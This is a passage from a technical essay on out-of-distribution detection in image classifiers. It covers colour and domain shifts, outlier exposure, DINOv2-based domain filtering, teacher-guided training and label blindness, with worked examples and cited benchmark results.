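The case for flagging such changes is strongest in medicine. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, says detectors should identify changes in the imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol or patient group, even though none of these affects the correct diagnosis. It counts an image as shifted if at least one such property differs from that of every training image, a definition that the red triangle meets. The training data contain no evidence of how well the network handles such an image. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), another survey, notes that most researchers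 look only for new classes, but that some also want to reject inputs with changes like these because the changes usually reduce accuracy a lot.

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a middle position, a criterion by Averly and Chao that sorts altered images of familiar classes by the model's own predictions instead of accepting or rejecting them all. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) points out that whether an image is rejected then depends on the specific model.

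That seems right, because the value of an alarm depends on how accurate the network remains after the change. Suppose a wrong label is five times as bad as having to check a flagged image. Flagging is then worthwhile if the network would be wrong more than 20% of the time. The skin-lesion classifiers that Anthony and colleagues trained had error rates of about 9% on clean photographs, 29% with purple ink and 18% with black, so only purple ink would justify an alarm. If a wrong label were ten times as bad as a check, both inks would justify one. Flagging a red triangle would never be worthwhile if the network always labelled it correctly.

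Nobody can measure this accuracy without labelled examples of the change, and an engineer who had them could add them to the training set. The criterion can't be applied until someone has labelled some red shapes, but it doesn't take many. If the network labels 60 red shapes in a row correctly, its error rate on red shapes is below 5% with about 95% confidence. An alarm is therefore most useful for the first few images in a new colour, which someone can then check. If the network's labels are correct, the engineer can reasonably turn off the alarm for that colour.

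The two goals can also be compatible. Li and colleagues' objection about network design concerns alarms based on class probabilities, but a distance score can still flag a colour change that doesn't affect the logits. Whether wider training data preserves that response depends on what kind of variation the data covers.

### What random recolouring teaches

Suppose a network is trained to tell triangles from squares, and the triangle logit exceeds the square logit by 2 for a typical triangle. The loss is then log(1 + e⁻²), or 0.127. Now suppose half of the triangles are red and half are green, and colour raises this gap to 3 for the red ones and lowers it to 1 for the green ones. The losses are 0.049 and 0.313, which average 0.181. The average is higher because the loss curve bends upwards, so the loss increases more for green triangles than it decreases for red ones. Training therefore reduces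 the influence of colour on the logits.

Training on grey images gives no gradient on a weight difference between colour channels, so only weight decay can remove it. Random recolouring, by contrast, trains the network against letting that difference affect the label. An engineer who recolours training images to make a network more robust may therefore also remove some of the response that a detector could have used.

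Training on several colours can also make a network ignore colours that never occurred in training. Suppose a single unit with weights a, b and c for red, green and blue carries all the information about shape. It outputs a for pure red, b for pure green and c for pure blue. If all three colours must produce the same logits, the three weights have to be equal. A half-strength yellow (0.5, 0.5, 0) then gives the same output, although the network has never received a yellow shape. In a larger network, individual units may still respond differently to each colour as long as the differences cancel out in the logits, so a distance score may still detect the yellow shape even if the energy score cannot.

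The skin-lesion experiments partly fit this, since colour jitter helped distance scores detect every ink but made red ink harder to detect from the highest class probability. However, the jitter never changed the hue, so the experiments did not test full recolouring.

### Colour as a clue and labelled outliers

Making colour predict the class would give the network a feature for it, but at the risk of wrong labels, so few engineers would choose this as a safety measure. The usual alternative is outlier exposure, which adds images from outside the known classes and trains the network to be undecided about them. The loss, as Li and colleagues write it, is

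(average loss on familiar images) + α · (average loss on outliers),

where α sets the weight of the outliers. The target for an outlier is an equal probability for every class. With three classes, an outlier's loss is lowest, at about 1.10, when each probability is one third. If the network gives a red triangle probabilities of 0.997, 0.002 and 0.001, the loss is about 4.38. Using red triangles as outliers would therefore create a strong gradient towards a feature for redness.

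How well that feature detects other colours depends on the outliers. Consider a unit that computes

max(0, R − 0.5G − 0.5B).

Suppose a network has a unit that outputs how far a pixel's red value exceeds the average of its green and blue values, or 0 if it doesn't. The unit outputs 0 for grey of any brightness and 1 for pure red, so it separates red outliers perfectly from grey shapes. It also outputs 0 for pure green and pure blue, so training on red outliers alone could produce a detector that misses both. If the engineer adds green and blue outliers, training can produce a matching unit for each. Together, the three units detect every colour, because any pixel that isn't grey has at least one channel above the average of the other two. Outliers in three colours may therefore be enough to cover all hues, but none of these units would respond to a change in sharpness or image type.

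Outlier exposure can also reduce the network's accuracy. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using a separate collection of photographs as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most collections of new classes, but not on MNIST, whose digits look very different from photographs. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images, and by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar classes.

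That loss of accuracy is expected, because training pushed the network towards equal class probabilities for unusual inputs. If a red triangle were used as an outlier, the loss would be deliberate, since the target probability for "triangle" would be only one third. A separate yes-or-no output for "unfamiliar" could in principle avoid this by leaving the class probabilities alone, but it would still learn only from the outliers supplied.

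### How far the lesson transfers

There is evidence that outlier exposure transfers to some extent between kinds of object, so the training outliers may not need to match every future change. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) used an image generator to insert unfamiliar objects into street scenes. Only 20 of its 90 outlier classes also occurred in the test sets. Removing those 20 classes lowered overall performance, but the paper attributes this to the smaller variety of outliers and concludes that the detector generalises to objects it has never encountered. A quarter of the outliers gave most of the benefit, with no measurable loss on familiar objects.

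A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that wider training data has limits. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unfamiliar". The network correctly labelled bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training on only two kinds of outlier did little to teach it what else might be unfamiliar.

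Using many outliers doesn't guarantee success either. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar and 800 others as outliers, then tested on other image collections. Ordinary outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 0.858, but its FPR@95 was still 69.2%. The paper's method lowered the FPR@95 to 63.6%, but the AUROC also fell, to 0.808. The outliers all came from the same source as the familiar images, so they had much the same range of visual styles.

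The reverse problem arises when the outliers come from a different source than the familiar images. According to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a detector then tends to overfit the difference in appearance between the two collections. This can help with a constant attribute, because the network learns to respond to something that never varied in the familiar images. But it learns only the differences that separate those two collections. If the familiar shapes are grey and sharp and the outliers are coloured and blurred, blur alone may be enough to distinguish them, and the network may learn nothing about colour.

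*RODEO* (2025) compares a fixed set of outliers from ImageNet with outliers generated to suit each dataset. The table gives AUROC for some of the datasets.

| Familiar images | ImageNet outliers | Outliers suited to the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 | 0.874 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.900 | 0.994 |
| Manufactured items | 0.646 | 0.615 |
| CT scans of the head | 0.618 | 0.873 |
| MRI scans of the brain | 0.693 | 0.763 |
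| Covid-19 images | 0.627 | 0.796 |

Using outliers suited to the dataset made practically no difference for CIFAR-10, whose images are everyday photographs, but improved results on head scans by 25.5 percentage points. A broad range of everyday photographs apparently teaches a network little about how one scan can differ from another. However, suited outliers were not better for the manufactured items.

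These experiments mostly test new objects or abnormalities, and none changes only one attribute of an object. They give some reason to expect a network exposed to several colours to detect another colour, but much less reason to expect it to detect an unusual stain or camera.

### Pretrained features as a first filter

Another way to widen coverage is to use a network already trained on very varied images and leave it unchanged. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues run the pretrained DINOv2 alongside the classifier trained on a single domain, an approach they call domain filtering.

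The filter computes DINOv2's representation of every training image and measures how far each image lies from its nearest neighbours among them (K = 50). A new image counts as unfamiliar if its distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training images' distances. Any other image goes on to an ordinary detector, which uses the classifier's own representation to look for new classes within the domain.

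For the ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue, the filter reduced the FPR@95 on other domains from 13.2% to 0.2% for nearest-neighbour distance and from 61.2% to 0.7% for ReAct. The table shows averages over ten datasets, excluding the rock photographs.

| Detector | Other domains | Other domains, with filter | Withheld classes | Withheld classes, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 25.8% | 2.5% | 64.4% | 64.3% |
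| ReAct | 47.7% | 4.1% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 16.2% | 11.8% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| Pretrained features alone | 0.9% | – | 79.7% | – |

The last row shows why the second detector is necessary. DINOv2's features separate a slide from a street scene almost perfectly, but they separate a new tissue type from a known one poorly. The filter barely changes the results for withheld classes.

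The small gain for Mahalanobis distance is odd, because if the filter catches nearly all images from other domains, the choice of detector after it should hardly matter. The remaining 11.8% may come from the way the two scores were combined, and treating the filter's alarm as final might work better.

Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile also causes false alarms on about 1% of familiar images and makes the filter vulnerable to unusual training images. For the rock photographs, nearest-neighbour distance with the filter still had an FPR@95 of 52.5%. Yang and colleagues blame outliers such as the marble countertop, which pushed the threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. The threshold depended on about 12 of the roughly 1,250 training images. Moving it to the 98th percentile reduced the FPR@95 to 27.9%.

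The pretrained features worked well on rocks when used alone, with an FPR@95 of 6.6%, so most of the difficulty was in the threshold rather than the representation. Removing a dozen unsuitable photographs from the training set might have worked as well as using a lower percentile, but someone would have had to look at them.

The filter's success supports the idea that broad training produces features that single-domain training doesn't. It is weaker evidence for the claim that single-domain training erases such features. A frozen DINOv2 could detect other domains better because it has information that the classifier lacks, or because both have the information but it is larger and easier to use in DINOv2's features.

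### Why further training loses the benefit

Training DINOv2 further on the slides would be simpler than running a second network, but in the benchmark such training made DINOv2 much worse at detecting other domains. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages what a network learned before.

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues use a linear model to explain why this could happen. Its input is x = y·a + s, where the label y is +1 or −1, the direction a distinguishes the classes, and s is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes a representation z = Ax and then a logit wᵀz, and training minimises

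average of log(1 + exp(−y·wᵀAx)) + (λ/2)(‖w‖² + ‖A‖²).

The second term is weight decay. Any part of A that responds to directions other than a increases this penalty without helping to predict the label. At the best solution, A therefore responds only to a, and a change in any other direction doesn't change the representation. The formula doesn't include the starting weights, so good pretraining cannot change this solution.

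It can change how long training takes to get there. As the first-layer arithmetic showed, weight decay may be far too slow to remove a response during a short training run. Deep networks can also damage the response in a way that linear models can't, because their layers share weights between tasks. When training changes a layer to separate tissue types better, it also changes how that layer passes on colour or texture, even if no gradient acts on those properties directly.

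Detection also depends on how far the change moves the representation compared with the usual distance between familiar images. Suppose a change of domain moves the representation by 0.3 and a typical familiar image lies 0.2 from its nearest neighbour, so the change is easy to detect. If further training spreads the familiar images until their nearest neighbours are typically 1 away, the same movement may be missed. The representation still contains the features that register the change, but nearest-neighbour distance is much worse at detecting it.

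One solution is to freeze the pretrained network and train only a new final layer. Yang and colleagues cite work by Kumar and others in which retraining the whole network improved accuracy on familiar data but gave results up to 7% worse on altered data than training only the final layer. Freezing preserves the broad features, but it also preserves their weakness at recognising new classes within the domain.

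### Teacher-guided training

Yang and colleagues' later method tries to put both kinds of information into one network. It trains a student network to predict both the labels and part of the representation of a frozen teacher network, DINOv2.

For each training image x, the method takes the teacher's representation u(x) and subtracts the average over all training images, μ. It then removes the directions that separate the class averages. The remainder, called the class-suppressed residual, is

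r(x) = (I − P)(u(x) − μ),

where P projects onto the class directions. For example, suppose that the teacher's representation has one direction for tissue type and one for the strength of the stain, and that a slide lies at (3, 0.4) relative to the average. The residual is (0, 0.4), which contains only the stain.

A small extra network, h, predicts this residual from the student's representation z. The total loss is

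L = L_class + λ · average of [1 − cos(h(z), r(x))],

where L_class is the usual classification loss and λ is 1 in the main experiments. The cosine compares only directions, so an accurate prediction gives a second term of 0 whatever its length. After training, the engineers discard both the teacher and h, so the student costs no more to run than an ordinary classifier.

Averaged over eight datasets, the method lowered a ResNet-50's FPR@95 on other domains from 25.55% to 13.94% with Mahalanobis distance and from 26.43% to 15.65% with ViM. For nearest-neighbour distance, the results table shows a drop from 34.98% to 22.71%, or 12.27 points, but the abstract gives 12.87. Mahalanobis distance also improved on withheld classes, from 70.12% to 59.07%. *Domain Feature Collapse* argued that no single representation can be best at both tasks when the training data come from one domain. These results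 are consistent with that, but they show that ordinary training falls well short of the best compromise.

The improvement still leaves the student far behind its teacher, which had an FPR@95 of 1.09% on other domains. When the student was also a DINOv2, its FPR@95 with Mahalanobis distance fell only from 22.30% to 21.46%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a student can learn little from a teacher with the same starting weights, although this student was losing its broad features during training, and the teacher might have been expected to help it keep them. Classification accuracy rose by 7.7 points for rocks and 4.8 for food, but fell by 4.1 for yoga poses.

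The best value of λ also depends on the detector. For satellite images from other domains, raising λ from 1 to 1.5 worsened the energy score's FPR@95 from 10.3% to 23.1% but improved ReAct's from 28.7% to 14.8%. An engineer without examples of unfamiliar images could not have known which value to choose.

A more basic limitation is that the method may not teach the student about an attribute that never varies in training. If every training image is grey, the teacher's response to colour may be the same for all of them, say 0.2. The average is then also 0.2, and subtracting it leaves 0. The target therefore contains nothing about colour, so the student can match it without learning to represent colour. Keeping the average in the target would not help, because h could add 0.2 to every prediction without using the student's representation.

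The student can learn from the teacher only about properties that vary somewhat among the training images, such as the strength of a stain. That may be enough to detect a street scene, which differs from a slide in many such properties, but it doesn't guarantee that the student will detect a red triangle. The domain filter avoids this problem because it applies DINOv2 to the new image itself, where the response to colour could change from 0.2.

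### Label blindness

Labels lead a classifier to neglect whatever they don't depend on, but training the detector without labels can fail in a similar way. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove this in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* Their label-blindness theorem concerns networks that learn from a substitute task, such as working out how far an image is rotated.

The proof has the same form as the one for domain feature collapse. The substitute task depends on one part of the image, x₁, while an independent part, x₂, determines the class. A minimal sufficient representation z for the task therefore contains no information about x₂ (I(x₂;z) = 0). Choosing training images from particular classes doesn't help, because the choice depends on x₂ and leaves the distribution of x₁ unchanged. The network learns the same representation whichever classes are known, so no score computed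 from that representation can distinguish a known class from a new one.

Suppose an engineer trains a network to name the colour of triangles and squares, which come in many colours independently of their outline, and hopes to detect circles. The network can do its task with a representation that records only colour, but that representation cannot distinguish a red circle from a red triangle. A network that learns it will miss new shapes, just as the grey classifier misses new colours.

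Like the theorem on domain feature collapse, this one relies on the doubtful assumption that training discards everything it can. To see whether something similar happens in practice, Yang and colleagues withheld a quarter of the classes in three datasets and tried to detect images from those classes. SimCLR, one of the methods they tested, learns without labels by giving similar representations to altered versions of the same photograph. CLIPN is a pretrained network that compares images with the names of the classes. The table gives AUROC.

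| Method | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, highest class probability | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, nearest-neighbour distance | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Rotation task, nearest-neighbour distance | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Reconstruction with a diffusion model | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, highest class probability | 0.587 | 0.765 | 0.805 |

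Most results without labels are close to chance, as the theory would predict, because a network can match two versions of a photograph from the person's face, hair or background without using the expression. But the experiment doesn't show that the representations lack information about expression. A distance score might also fail because large differences between people hide small differences between expressions. Training an oracle on labelled expressions could distinguish between these explanations.

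The failure is also limited to new classes that look much like the known ones. Yang and colleagues found that SimCLR did well when the unfamiliar images came from a quite different dataset. They recommend label-free detectors when missing a new class would do little harm, or when the training task is closely related to the labels.

Whether a network flags a change of colour depends heavily on its training task. The SimCLR networks were trained without labels, but they had to give similar representations to differently coloured versions of the same photograph, including grey ones, so training still pushed them to ignore colour. Such a network might detect images from a new tissue scanner and still treat a red triangle like a grey one.

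### Attributes that the larger dataset also lacked

Broad pretraining could solve the problem of the grey shapes if colour varied in the larger dataset and the training task rewarded the network for representing it. Colour varies in photographs, but a task that randomly recolours them may not reward the network for representing colour. A filter that works for street scenes therefore still needs testing on red and grey shapes that are otherwise identical.

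The no-free-generalisation theorem, cited by Yang, Yu and Desell, gives a theoretical reason to expect some gaps to remain. If one representation retains less information about the image than another, some label can always be predicted from the fuller representation but not from the reduced one. Every network that compresses its input must therefore lose something. The theorem doesn't identify what is lost, and it could be a detail that no user would care about.

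CLIPN's results suggest that the gaps can matter. It did better than the labelled classifier on cars and food, but scored only 0.587 on facial expressions, and two other scores on the same network were below 0.5. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the captions in its pretraining data. Many gave the make and model of a car, while a caption with the word "angry" might accompany a picture of a fist. The data did contain faces, but the captions did not reliably connect them with the expressions the detector had to recognise. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the labelled classifier also struggled with facial expressions.

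Larger models reduce such gaps only slowly. Li and colleagues tested the largest DINOv2 on images from ImageNet and from a set of new classes chosen to resemble it. Even an oracle had an error (1 minus AUROC) of more than 5%. The best ordinary score had a considerably higher error, so even where pretraining had produced useful features, a detector didn't necessarily use the right ones.

Yang and colleagues tried to address unseen attributes directly in *Domain Feature Collapse*. They chose chest X-rays because DINOv2 had probably not been trained on them, and they argue that the same is true of colon slides. The pretrained features separated the two with an FPR@95 of 0.1%, which the researchers take as evidence that the filter doesn't depend on having memorised either domain.

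The result shows that a filter can work on images unlike most everyday photographs. But X-rays and slides differ in texture, outline and contrast, which all vary widely in ordinary photographs, so DINOv2 could separate them with features it learned from quite different subjects. The test would be harder if the two kinds of image differed only in a property that was nearly constant in the pretraining data.

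Sensors provide realistic examples of such properties. Yang and colleagues mention agricultural monitors that, after an upgrade, begin to receive multispectral images, which record more bands of light than the usual red, green and blue. If software discards the extra bands to fit the image to a three-channel network, the network cannot detect them, however much pretraining it has had. If the software instead maps the new bands onto the three channels, the result may look like an oddly coloured photograph, and a network trained to ignore odd colours may not flag it.

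In a controlled test based on the original example, researchers could pretrain one network on a large photograph collection and another on the same collection converted to grey, without random recolouring. Each network would then act as a filter for a classifier of grey shapes. If only the network pretrained in colour flagged red triangles, variation in colour during pretraining would explain why the filter worked. If both flagged them, the response to colour would have come from the starting weights or from features learned for other purposes. Repeating the comparison with random recolouring, as in the usual training recipe, would show how much of that response the recolouring removes.
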